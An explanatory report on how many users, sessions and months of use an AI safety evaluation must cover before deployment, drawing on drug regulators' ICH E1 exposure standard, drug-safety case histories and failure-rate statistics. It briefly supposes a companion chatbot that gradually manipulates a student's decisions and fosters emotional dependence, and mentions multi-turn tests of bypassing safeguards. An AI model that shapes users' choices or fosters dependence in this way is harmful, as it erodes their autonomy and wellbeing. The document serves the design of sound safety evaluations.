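# How much long-duration use a safety evaluation must cover before an AI model is deployed

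## What counts as long-duration use, and why a short test may miss its failures

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model causes or contributes to harm. Evaluators send the model a set of prompts and grade each reply against a written standard. The failure rate is the share of replies that fall short. Developers run many such tests before they release a model. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), guidance from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists three decisions that draw on the results: whether the model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should work on.

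A safety evaluation measures what a model tends to do when a request could lead to harm, while a capability test measures what it can do, such as solve an equation or write a working program. The user may intend the harm, or may have an innocent reason to ask about a risky subject, such as the right dose of a drug. Anthropic points out that when a developer calls a new model safer than the last one, the developer means that it scored better on a particular set of tests. The claim therefore depends on how well those tests measure safety.

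Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a worked example. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of replies that did not help with the harm. That share was 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of a conversation) and 99.53% with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer website, so the failure rates were about 5% and 0.5%. It also sent harmless requests on sensitive subjects and counted needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first test.

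Each of those tests lasted one turn: one user message and the model's reply. Anthropic also runs multi-turn tests, in which its policy experts describe an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and a second Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately for the whole conversation. One set of tests, on covert influence campaigns, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Outside evaluators also test the model, and their input contributes to the launch decision.

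Other developers work in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card update, has sections on challenging prompts, multi-turn attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and mental-health conversations with simulated users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for bad behaviour.

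Still, much of the field tests one reply at a time. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, observe that conversational safety evaluations often use a single harmful prompt, although people hold long conversations with the deployed systems. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, call tests of isolated inputs and outputs "static" and add that evaluations with several turns often assume a malicious user. Neither design closely matches how an ordinary person uses a chatbot when they talk to it every evening and aren't trying to make it fail.

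How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) separates two goals that developers tend to pursue together. One is to see how a model responds in stressful situations that will hardly ever come up. The other is to learn what undesired behaviour the model will show in real use, and how often. An estimate of that frequency is only as good as the match between the test and real use, including the length of use.

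### Four kinds of long use

The simplest kind of long-duration use is a single conversation that runs to hundreds of turns. A session is one continuous conversation with a chatbot, or one continuous run of an agent (a model that acts through software tools). The natural measure of a chatbot session's length is the number of turns.

A person can use a model for a long time without ever having a long session. Ten minutes every evening for three months comes to about 90 ordinary sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion daily for several months. Every reply passes a standard safety evaluation, yet the system gradually shapes the student's decisions and emotional dependence. They suggest several ways this could happen. Slightly biased answers might have little effect individually but a real effect when a person hears them repeatedly, for example while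 hiring staff. Warm, empathetic replies might lead to an attachment that no single exchange would produce.

In cases like the student's, the failure is what happens to the person, so a grader who reads only the transcript may find nothing to mark down. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs alone from evaluations of its effects on people's behaviour, their decisions and other connected systems. The second kind needs a comparison with similar people who don't use the model, because some people become lonelier or fall into a crisis in any three months whether or not they talk to a chatbot. The rate at which this happens among non-users is the background rate. Without it, evaluators can't tell how many of the bad outcomes among users are related to the model.

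Total use also depends on intensity. In a month, someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes a day accumulates five hours, and someone who uses it for four hours a day accumulates 120. A heavy user is a person whose total use is far above the typical user's, whether it comes in one very long session or in many sessions. Evaluators can learn little about heavy users from an average over all users, and a sample of a few hundred users may contain hardly any of them.

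Long-duration use also includes agents, which run commands, edit files or browse the web in pursuit of a goal, often with nobody watching. The sequence of an agent's actions in one run is its trajectory. Counting turns doesn't measure the length of a run, because a user may give one instruction in the morning and read one report at night, which makes a single turn. OpenAI notes that the trajectory in between can depend on hundreds of tool calls (requests to other software), the state of the code the agent is working on, and how the network responds. In a chat, the user reads each reply before sending the next message and may notice that something has gone wrong, but nobody checks an unattended agent's work between actions.

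A test can cover one of these kinds of use without covering the others. For example, a simulated user and a chatbot might exchange 500 turns in an hour. That is a long session, but it doesn't show how eight weeks of daily use affect a person. A claim of "long" testing therefore means little unless it specifies which quantity was long. The general term is exposure, which covers how many people have used a model or how many sessions have been run with it, how intensively, and for how long. Medicine uses the same term, and drug regulators set expectations for exposure, in numbers of patients and months of treatment, before they approve a drug for long-term use.

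### Why a reply depends on everything before it

Conversation length matters because a chatbot's input at turn 300 differs from its input at turn 1. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are normally the same at both turns.

A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while writing a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory. On the first turn, the window holds any standing instructions and the user's message. Each later turn adds the model's previous reply and the user's new message. By turn 300, if nothing has dropped out, the model is responding to 300 user messages and 299 of its own replies. A one-turn test covers only the case with no earlier exchanges.

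The model's own replies matter here as much as the user's messages. If a chatbot agrees at turn 40 to play a character, or accepts a user's claim that the neighbours are spying on him, that reply stays in the input for later turns. Testers have to find out by experiment whether later replies build on it or correct it, which they can't do with a test that stops at turn 5.

A context window holds a limited number of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. On several Claude models the limit is one million. When a conversation approaches the limit, the software has to make room. Anthropic describes a method called compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. A chat product may also drop the oldest text. Either way, a very long session can reach states that a short one never does. For example, a user might mention an eating disorder in her first message and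 ask for a diet plan several hundred turns later, when that message has been reduced to half a line of summary or removed.

A new session starts with nothing from earlier ones unless the product has memory across sessions, as many now do. For example, the coding agent Claude Code writes itself notes on commands it has learned, patterns it has noticed and mistakes to avoid. At the start of the next session, Anthropic's software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes, whichever limit comes first, into the context. A user's fortieth session may therefore start from a different input than their first, and a tester who opens a fresh account for every test won't see that difference.

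*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that "snapshot" evaluations, which judge a system at isolated moments, can miss risk that accumulates over a trajectory or through persistent memory. How often real systems drift in this way is a separate empirical question.

### Rare failures and delayed failures

A test can miss a failure that is rare or delayed. A rare failure affects a small share of users or sessions and can occur at any point. A delayed failure appears only after a certain amount of use. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, applies the term "delayed failures" to unsafe behaviour that emerges only after several apparently safe steps. The same idea applies to a chatbot that goes wrong at turn 300, or to a person who comes to harm in the eighth week of use.

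Running more short tests helps an evaluator find rare failures, but not failures that occur only late in a session. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 turns, however long the session has run, an evaluator who runs a million independent one-turn tests should expect to see it about ten times and has roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it. But if a failure never occurs before turn 300 and then occurs in one session in 20, no number of one-turn tests will reveal it.

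The table compares those million one-turn tests with a much smaller number of long ones, using made-up failure rates.

| Failure | Expected sightings in 1,000,000 one-turn tests | Expected sightings in 1,000 sessions of 400 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Rare: 1 in 100,000 at every turn | 10 | 4 |
| Delayed: 1 in 20 sessions, at turn 300 | 0 | 50 |
| Rare and delayed: 1 in 100,000 sessions, at turn 300 | 0 | 0.01 |

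Running a thousand long sessions would take substantial work and would still miss the failure in the bottom row 99 times out of 100. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 sessions that all got past turn 300 without a failure, which is at least 90 million turns. This estimate uses the rule of three: if none of *n* independent cases shows a failure, the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

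Two terms from medical statistics, hazard and cumulative incidence, describe this difference precisely. The hazard is the chance that a failure happens in the next unit of use, given that it has not happened yet. In the top row the hazard is the same at every turn, so an evaluator can test 400 single turns instead of one session of 400 and learn as much about the failure. In the other two rows the hazard is zero for 299 turns and then jumps, so short sessions cannot replace long ones. Cumulative incidence is the share of users who have had the failure by a stated point in their use. If every session in the table belongs to a different user, cumulative incidence at turn 400 is about 0.4% in the top row and 5% in the middle row. At turn 299 it is still zero in the middle row, so an evaluator who stopped there would conclude that the model does not have the failure.

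A failure that occurs only late in long sessions can also look rare when it is averaged over all sessions. If 1 in 100 sessions reaches turn 300 and 5% of those then fail, the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which may look tolerable in a summary. But people who have such long sessions face a 5% risk each time, and most of them are probably heavy users.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Steph Batalis (2026), a researcher at CSET, recommends that readers of any evaluation ask what the testers actually measured and what claims that supports. Batalis takes both questions from the way scientists learn to read each other's papers. A million one-turn tests without a failure support a strong claim about first turns, but they support a claim about turn 300 only if someone has separate grounds for thinking that the risk of failure at each turn stays constant as the conversation gets longer.

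Long use takes time to accumulate, but developers can avoid some of the wait. In a replay, the tester gives a new model the opening part of a recorded conversation and grades its next reply. OpenAI does this at large scale, though it generates only one reply per conversation and does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a staged release, the developer first gives a limited, monitored group access to the model, so some long use occurs while few people are at risk.

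Anyone planning or judging a pre-release evaluation then faces two questions. Do the tests include too few long sessions and heavy users to reflect how people will use the model? If so, how many users or sessions must evaluators observe, and for how long, before they can reasonably rule out a given failure?

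## How drug regulators set the number of patients and months

Since October 1994, drug regulators have had a written standard for how many people a company should observe before approval, and for how long. The standard is called ICH E1, after the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug-industry associations from the European Union, Japan and the United States agree on common technical requirements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it in March 1995 as *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) still lists it as current on its page *ICH E1 Population exposure*.

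The guideline applies to drugs that people take for more than six months, continuously or on and off, for conditions that don't threaten their lives. An asthma medicine is a typical case. Companies have no legal duty to follow it, and the FDA's notice says it doesn't bind the agency either.

### The three groups of patients

A company that follows E1 ends up with a large group of people who have taken the drug at all, a smaller group within it who have taken it for six months, and a still smaller one who have taken it for a year.

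| Patients | Time on the drug | What regulators expect to learn |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any, including short-term use | How often common early events happen (those that affect about 1% of patients within three months) |
| 300 to 600 | 6 months | Whether common events become more or less frequent, and whether delayed events occur in roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients |
| 100 | At least 12 months | Whether serious events appear late; if there are none, the true one-year rate is probably no more than 3% |

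Patients in the six-month group are followed for that long because, according to the information ICH had, most adverse events first occur within the first few months of treatment and are most frequent then. Six months is long enough to cover the usual peak and see what happens afterwards. The group's size also fits the frequencies in the table. If an event affects 1% of patients within six months, a group of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. For an event that affects 0.5%, the same chance requires about 600 patients.

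ICH added the one-year group because a few events may become more frequent or more severe with time, and some serious ones may not occur until after six months. If none of 100 patients has a serious event in a year, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the true rate. ICH had little information on how adverse events relate to length of treatment, so it called the choice of 100 patients largely a judgement, based on the chance of detecting an event and on what was practical. It also asked for more research on timing, so the observation behind the six-month group was provisional too.

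A 3% limit is weak reassurance for a widely used drug. If a million people take it for a year, a 3% rate means 30,000 people have a serious adverse event. A trial of 100 patients could easily show no such events if the true rate were 1% or 2%.

Patients in both long-term groups have to take the doses that doctors will prescribe, so a patient who takes a quarter of the normal dose for a year doesn't count toward either group.

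E1 gives no calculation for the total of 1,500. Japan accepted as few as 500, because it required companies to keep studying a drug after approval. FDA's *E2C Clinical Safety Data Management* (1996), a companion guideline on safety reports for marketed drugs, describes this requirement. For six years after approval, named institutions had to follow a few thousand patients, and the company reported on them every year. Because regulators knew the size of the group, they could calculate rates of side effects from it, which they can't do from doctors' scattered reports.

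### What the guideline does not promise

Regulators don't expect trials before approval to characterise events that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. With 1,500 patients, an event at exactly that rate would produce 1.5 cases on average and none about 22% of the time. A single case wouldn't be enough to estimate a rate. The companion guideline calls the detection of rare reactions at this stage "particularly difficult, if not impossible", partly because of the number of patients, but also because trials often exclude people at high risk, restrict which other medicines participants may take, and include little long-term treatment.

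E1 also warns that a trial's design limits what researchers can conclude about cause. If the trial has a placebo group, they can compare the rate of an event among patients on the drug directly with the background rate. If the comparison group takes another active drug, they can tell which drug has the higher rate, but not how either compares with no treatment. Without a comparison group, it is even harder to tell whether the drug caused an event, and ICH noted that longer studies often have no comparison group followed over the same period. As a result, the patients followed longest to detect delayed harm often provide the weakest evidence about its cause.

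### When regulators want more, and when they accept less

E1 lists four situations that call for more patients, longer treatment or both. In one, there is a specific reason to expect late or worsening harm, such as evidence from animal studies, a chemically related drug, or the way the body processes the new drug. In another, regulators need to measure the rate of a known, uncommon danger, for example because similar drugs cause it or a worrying case turned up in an early trial.

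Regulators may also want more evidence when the benefit is small or uncertain, or when it will reach only a fraction of the people who take the drug. The guideline's example of the last case is preventive treatment for healthy people, most of whom would never have developed the disease and so take on the drug's risks without benefiting. A benefit is uncertain when the trials measured a stand-in for patients' health, such as a laboratory result.

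In the remaining situation, a drug might raise the rate of an illness or cause of death that is already common among the patients. The trial then needs enough people to detect an increase of a size chosen in advance. Detecting an increase is much harder than waiting for a first case, since cases will occur in both groups whether or not the drug is harmful.

E1 allows fewer patients in some cases, for example when few people have the disease.

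Under the guideline, a company can usually apply for approval with six months of data and send the one-year data as soon as it is available. The United States and Japan require the one-year data before they approve the drug, while the European Union may accept it after approval. The first US submission for a drug that the FDA has designated a priority should include the one-year data, presumably because a faster review leaves less time for late data to arrive.

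### How many patients companies study in practice

Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, used the EMA's public assessment reports to examine the 200 medicines with new active substances that the EU approved through its central procedure from 2000 to 2010. The median number of people who had received at least one dose was 1,708 for the 161 standard medicines and 438 for the 39 orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. A British study of drugs licensed in the late 1980s had found a median of 1,480, so trial programmes had grown little in two decades.

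Of the 84 standard medicines for chronic use, 69 (82%) had at least 1,000 patients in total and 300 on the drug for six months, and 67 (80%) met the one-year criterion. These tests were lenient, because ICH anticipated a total of about 1,500 patients. Some assessment reports left out the long-term numbers. According to a note in the paper, missing figures counted as meeting the guideline, but the paper's table gives 69 and 67 only if they counted as failing. If they had counted as meeting it, 71 medicines (85%) would have passed each test. Either way, most of the medicines met the guideline, but a substantial minority apparently did not.

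Duijnhoven and colleagues conclude that the guideline is too weak because 300 patients for six months and 100 for a year are too few to detect long-term adverse events. They propose a long-term group of 1,000 to 1,500, about the total number of patients already expected under E1. If 1,000 patients completed a year with no serious event, the upper limit on the one-year rate would be 0.3%, compared with 3% for 100 patients. Only 25 of the 84 chronic-use medicines were known to have been taken by more than 1,000 patients for a year.

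Larger trials would delay useful drugs, and Duijnhoven and colleagues accept that most patients, doctors and companies would not tolerate a long delay. They also point out that no realistic trial before approval could detect some harms. For the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, they estimate that researchers would have needed about 60,000 patients to detect the increase in heart attacks. They propose gathering more of the evidence after approval, through observational studies, automated monitoring of health records, and "adaptive licensing". Under adaptive licensing, a company needs less evidence for its first approval, but it must continue its research and can keep the approval only if the results support it.

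This answer depends on companies doing the later studies. The same paper cites a review of the US system which found that companies often made slow progress on them or none. The paper also notes that voluntary reports of side effects work poorly for common illnesses that take a long time to develop, because a doctor has little reason to connect a heart attack with a tablet the patient started three years ago.

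The paper doesn't fully reconcile its call for a larger long-term group with its concern about delay. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because following 1,000 patients for a year takes no longer than following 100. The extra delay comes from recruitment and cost.

### Natalizumab: a rare harm whose risk grew each year

Natalizumab (Tysabri) treats multiple sclerosis. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation by Jones and Katz from the FDA's neurology division, describes five late-stage trials with about 4,000 patients. When the FDA approved the drug in November 2004, about 1,100 people with multiple sclerosis had taken it for at least a year, eleven times the number in E1. No patient in the trials had developed PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection, by then.

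Three months later, FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)* announced two cases, one of them fatal. Both patients had taken the drug for more than two years in follow-up trials that the FDA had required to confirm its benefit. A third patient, who had Crohn's disease, died after eight doses, or about seven months of treatment. The risk rose steeply with time on the drug, though it had no fixed starting point.

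EMA (2016) later published estimates for each year of treatment, from studies with 21,696 patients in total. The figures below apply to people who have antibodies to the virus that causes PML and had not previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. The right-hand column, calculated with the rule of three, shows how many such patients would have to go through each year of treatment to give a 95% chance of at least one case.

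| Year of treatment | PML cases per 1,000 patients | Patients needed to see a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 4 | 750 |
| 5 | 5 | 600 |
| 6 | 6 | 500 |

At the first-year rate, 1,100 patients would have about 0.1 cases on average, so finding none was likely even though the drug was dangerous. Following 5,000 patients for one year would probably have found none either, but following 1,500 patients in their third year would very likely have revealed the problem.

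The overall rate of PML among users also rose as they spent longer on the drug. The medical news site MDedge reports 102 cases among 82,732 patients in April 2011, or 1.2 per 1,000. About a year later, it reports 212 cases among 99,571, or 2.1 per 1,000. By June 2015 the estimate was 3.96 per 1,000, according to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. But the overall rate also rises as more users reach the riskier later years, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how long those users had been taking the drug.

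The FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market in 2006 but required every patient to be registered. Jones and Katz credit this nearly complete follow-up with revealing two risk factors, longer treatment and previous use of immune-suppressing drugs. Doctors could then monitor the patients at highest risk more closely.

### Rofecoxib: a harm that looked delayed and probably wasn't

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, is a common example of a drug whose danger emerged late. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told a US Senate committee in 2004 that the original safety data covered about 5,000 patients and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reports that the agency's reviewers were less comfortable at the time, finding it hard to draw conclusions from so few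 events among patients who had taken different doses for different lengths of time.

After rofecoxib was approved, its manufacturer, Merck, ran an 8,000-patient trial comparing it with another painkiller, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had more cardiovascular events. The trial had no placebo group, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not reasonably go without pain relief. It therefore could not show whether rofecoxib raised the risk or naproxen lowered it, which is the weakness of active comparisons that E1 describes.

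Merck's three-year APPROVe trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,587 people with a history of bowel polyps. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 when the results showed more heart attacks and strokes among those taking it. The first published report put the start of the increase at 18 months. If that is right, a one-year trial could not have found the harm.

The evidence for that delay proved unreliable. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the report, corrected it in 2006. Physician's First Watch (2006) quotes the journal's statistical consultant, who wrote that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe. Merck stood by the 18-month figure. HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study* cites a letter from the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who noted that the two groups' event curves generally began to separate within four to six months. More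 patients had also dropped out of the rofecoxib group because of side effects (32% against 25%), which may have distorted the timing.

The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), reports that 59 people in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group had a heart attack, had a stroke, or died from cardiovascular or related causes. The hazard was 1.79 times as high with rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 2.73), and that ratio did not change substantially over time.

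So the risk was probably there from early on, but too few events happened in the first months for anyone to see it. The harm was not rare. In groups of nearly 1,300 people each, about 4.6% of those on rofecoxib and 2.6% of those on placebo had an event. Heart attacks and strokes happen often enough without the drug that no single case stood out, which is why E1 makes an exception for drugs that may add to a high background rate. In a case like this, a larger placebo-controlled trial might have found the harm sooner than a longer one.

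### Fialuridine: a common harm that short trials missed

Fialuridine was an experimental drug for hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health planned to give it to 15 outpatients for 24 weeks. *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (FIAU)* (1995) describes how one patient suddenly developed liver failure in week 13. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but over the next few weeks six more patients became severely ill. Five of the 15 died, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995).

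Seven severe cases among 15 patients is a rate of 47%. If that was the true rate, a group of only five patients on the same treatment would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one severe case, if followed for long enough. Earlier trials had been much shorter. The Institute of Medicine describes one in which patients took the drug for four weeks, with about six patients planned for each dose. Adding patients to so short a trial would probably have helped little.

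Harm could also appear well after the last dose. In one patient, nerve damage began five months after treatment ended. The Institute of Medicine reports that the investigators were not convinced the drug was responsible, partly because of the gap and partly because he had had similar symptoms years before. A trial that stops observing patients when treatment ends will miss cases like this, and a long gap makes doctors doubt that the drug caused the cases they do see.

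Investigators and regulators disagreed about whether anyone could have prevented the deaths. BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994) reported that an NIH panel called them "an unavoidable accident" caused by a new form of delayed toxicity. The Institute of Medicine also judged them unavoidable, but the FDA warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting and protocol rules. The consumer group Public Citizen argued that animal studies about ten years earlier had given a clear warning of liver damage. According to the Institute of Medicine, when the 1993 trial began, the researchers knew of eight deaths among people in earlier trials of fialuridine and a related compound, including one from liver failure, and the only completed six-month animal study was in mice. Under E1, which came a year later, regulators have reason to demand more data before approval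 if animal studies or related drugs raise a suspicion of late harm.

### How often safety problems emerge after approval

These three drugs are well known because of their safety problems, so they can't show how often approval misses a problem. Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues studied 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted a safety event when the FDA withdrew a drug for safety reasons, added a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or issued a safety communication. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% of the drugs had at least one such event over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and three were withdrawals. The median time from approval to an event was 4.2 years, according to Becker's Hospital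 Review's *1 in 3 new drugs have safety issues after FDA approval*.

European figures are similar. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* finds that 53 (29%) of the 185 medicines the EMA approved in the same decade had a safety communication or withdrawal. Few such safety problems end in withdrawal. *How safe are new drugs?* finds that 19 (3.6%) of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 later left the market for safety reasons.

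A warning can take four years to appear even when the harm develops quickly. For example, a reaction that occurs on the first day of treatment in 1 in 20,000 patients may take years to discover, because many thousands of people have to take the drug and somebody has to notice the pattern. The studies therefore don't show how many of these problems longer trials would have caught, how many needed larger trials, and how many no trial of realistic size could have caught.

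The reported rate is higher for drugs that the FDA approves early on limited evidence. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and found that 36 (69%) later had safety actions, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions added to the label's ordinary warnings, a type of change that Downing and colleagues did not count, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included a safety analysis, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring finds more harm, but the FDA may also have asked for those analyses because it already had concerns about the drugs.

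## Calculating how many users to observe, and for how long

The 3% limit that ICH E1 gives for 100 patients comes from a calculation that also applies to conversations. Suppose that a failure occurs in a share *p* of sessions and that sessions are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The probability that one session has no failure is 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* sessions all have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

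A clean test could be luck. To find the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time, set that probability to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and recommend it to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or complications in keyhole operations. They advise using it for more than 30 patients. With 10 patients the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact answer is 26%, but with 100 patients the two are almost equal.

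| Users or sessions, none with a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate | Failures per million users at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, so an evaluator needs about 50% more sessions. But reducing the limit tenfold requires ten times as many sessions.

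If one session fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator therefore needs 3,000 sessions with no failure or about 4,700 with one. The evaluator should choose between these plans in advance, because extending a 3,000-session test whenever exactly one failure occurs gives the model a second chance to pass. This raises the risk of passing a model that fails in 1 of every 1,000 sessions from 5% to nearly 8%.

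### Ruling out a failure, or having a good chance of seeing it

The same formula also gives the chance, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, that a planned test will include at least one case of a failure of known frequency. If a failure affects 1 in 1,000 users, a test with 1,500 users has a 78% chance of including a case.

If 1,500 users show no failure, the evaluator can say that they would probably have seen a 1-in-1,000 failure, but not that they have ruled it out, since more than one such test in five would miss it. With 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above 1 in 500. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure, the evaluator needs to observe about 3,000 users.

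The 95% describes the test, and neither statement gives the probability that the model is safe. If the true rate were 1 in 500, only 5% of tests with 1,500 users would come out clean. How likely the rate is to be below 1 in 500 also depends on what evaluators had reason to believe beforehand. Statisticians express this as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible rate before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends building the prior from real information, because priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting estimates. For example, after 1,500 clean sessions, a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 1,500, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives about 1 in 3,000. Evaluators of a new model could instead base the prior on the previous version's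 record, if they have reason to think the two behave alike.

Upper limits can also mislead when people treat them as estimates. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism in the rule of three compounds when someone combines several risks. Suppose evaluators check 3,000 sessions for ten kinds of failure and find none. The upper limit for each kind is 0.1%, and adding the ten limits gives 1%. But because no session had any of the ten failures, the limit on the combined rate is still 0.1%. It is a similar mistake to compare one model's upper limit with another's observed rate. If one model has no failures in 300 sessions and another has two in 1,000, the first model's limit (1%) is higher than the second's observed rate (0.2%), but this doesn't show that the second model is safer.

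### Why total time is not enough

The calculation so far counts users or sessions but ignores how long each was observed. Researchers often include duration by adding up the time each person was observed, a total called person-time. In an example from the FDA's guidance for its safety reviewers, two patients who each take a drug for six months together contribute one patient-year.

A study of 1,200 people who use a chatbot for one month and a study of 100 people who use it for a year both supply 1,200 person-months. They are equally informative if the hazard is the same in month ten as in month one, but they can differ completely if the hazard changes. The table gives the chance that each study includes at least one case.

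| Monthly hazard | 1,200 people for 1 month | 100 people for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 in every month | 95% | 95% |
| 1 in 400 in month 1, then zero | 95% | 22% |
| Zero in months 1 and 2, then 1 in 400 | 0% | 92% |

The one-month study can't detect a failure that starts in month three. The year-long study follows 100 people, which is too few to detect an uncommon failure that occurs only at the start. A developer who doesn't know when a failure would begin needs to observe both a large group for a short time and a smaller one for a long time, which is how E1 arranges its patients.

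The FDA tells its reviewers to rely on a single person-time rate only when they can safely assume a constant hazard. Otherwise they should calculate a separate rate for each month. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), a guideline for drug companies, adds that pooled analyses should generally leave out the earliest short trials. Many participants in those trials had little or no chance of having the reaction, so including them makes the drug look safer. An AI developer would make the same mistake by adding a million one-turn tests to the denominator for a failure that takes 300 turns to appear.

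### Users who leave before the end

People stop using products, so the group an evaluator can observe shrinks every month. In this made-up study, 1,000 people start using a chatbot and most leave within three months.

| Month | Users at start | Failures | Hazard | Users who leave at month's end | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 500 | 0% |
| 2 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 300 | 0% |
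| 3 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 96 | 2% |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | 3% | – | 4.9% |

Each month's hazard is the number of failures that month divided by the number of users at the start of it. The cumulative incidence is 1 minus the product of the chances of getting through each month without a failure. By the end of month four it is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or 4.9%.

Two simpler calculations give much lower figures. Dividing the seven failures by 1,000 users gives 0.7%. Dividing them by the 1,800 person-months of use gives 0.39% a month, or about 1.5% over four months. Both understate the risk to long-term users because they include the many people who left before that risk began. The month-by-month method is a life table. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is closely related but uses the exact time of each event. The FDA suggests this approach when the hazard changes or the group under observation shrinks.

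Because the 4.9% is based on only seven failures, the true value could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. In month four, 100 people were left, so even if none of them had failed, the study would have ruled out only a hazard above 3% for that month. A report on long use should therefore state how many people remained at each point as well as how many started.

Planners can allow for dropout by enrolling more users at the start. If 20% of the remaining users leave each month, a study that needs 300 people to complete three months must start with about 590. A six-month study must start with about 1,140, and a year-long study with about 4,370.

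The life table also assumes that the people who left had the same risk as those who stayed, which may well be false. A user upset by a chatbot may delete it and stop answering the researchers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users finish a study without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.33% on the failure rate. But if five of the 100 who left did so because of a failure, the true rate was at least 0.5%.

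For this reason, the FDA asks drug companies to find out why each participant left, and regards "lost to follow-up" as an unhelpful answer. Its reviewers look especially hard at such vague explanations, and when information is missing they may recalculate the result assuming the worst happened. In slides from 2024, FDA statisticians recommend following everyone in a randomised trial until the end, including people who stop treatment. They say this matters for harms that take a long time to develop, such as fractures, but can make a signal harder to detect if many participants stop treatment early. A chatbot study could do the same by interviewing people in month six even if they stopped using the product in month two.

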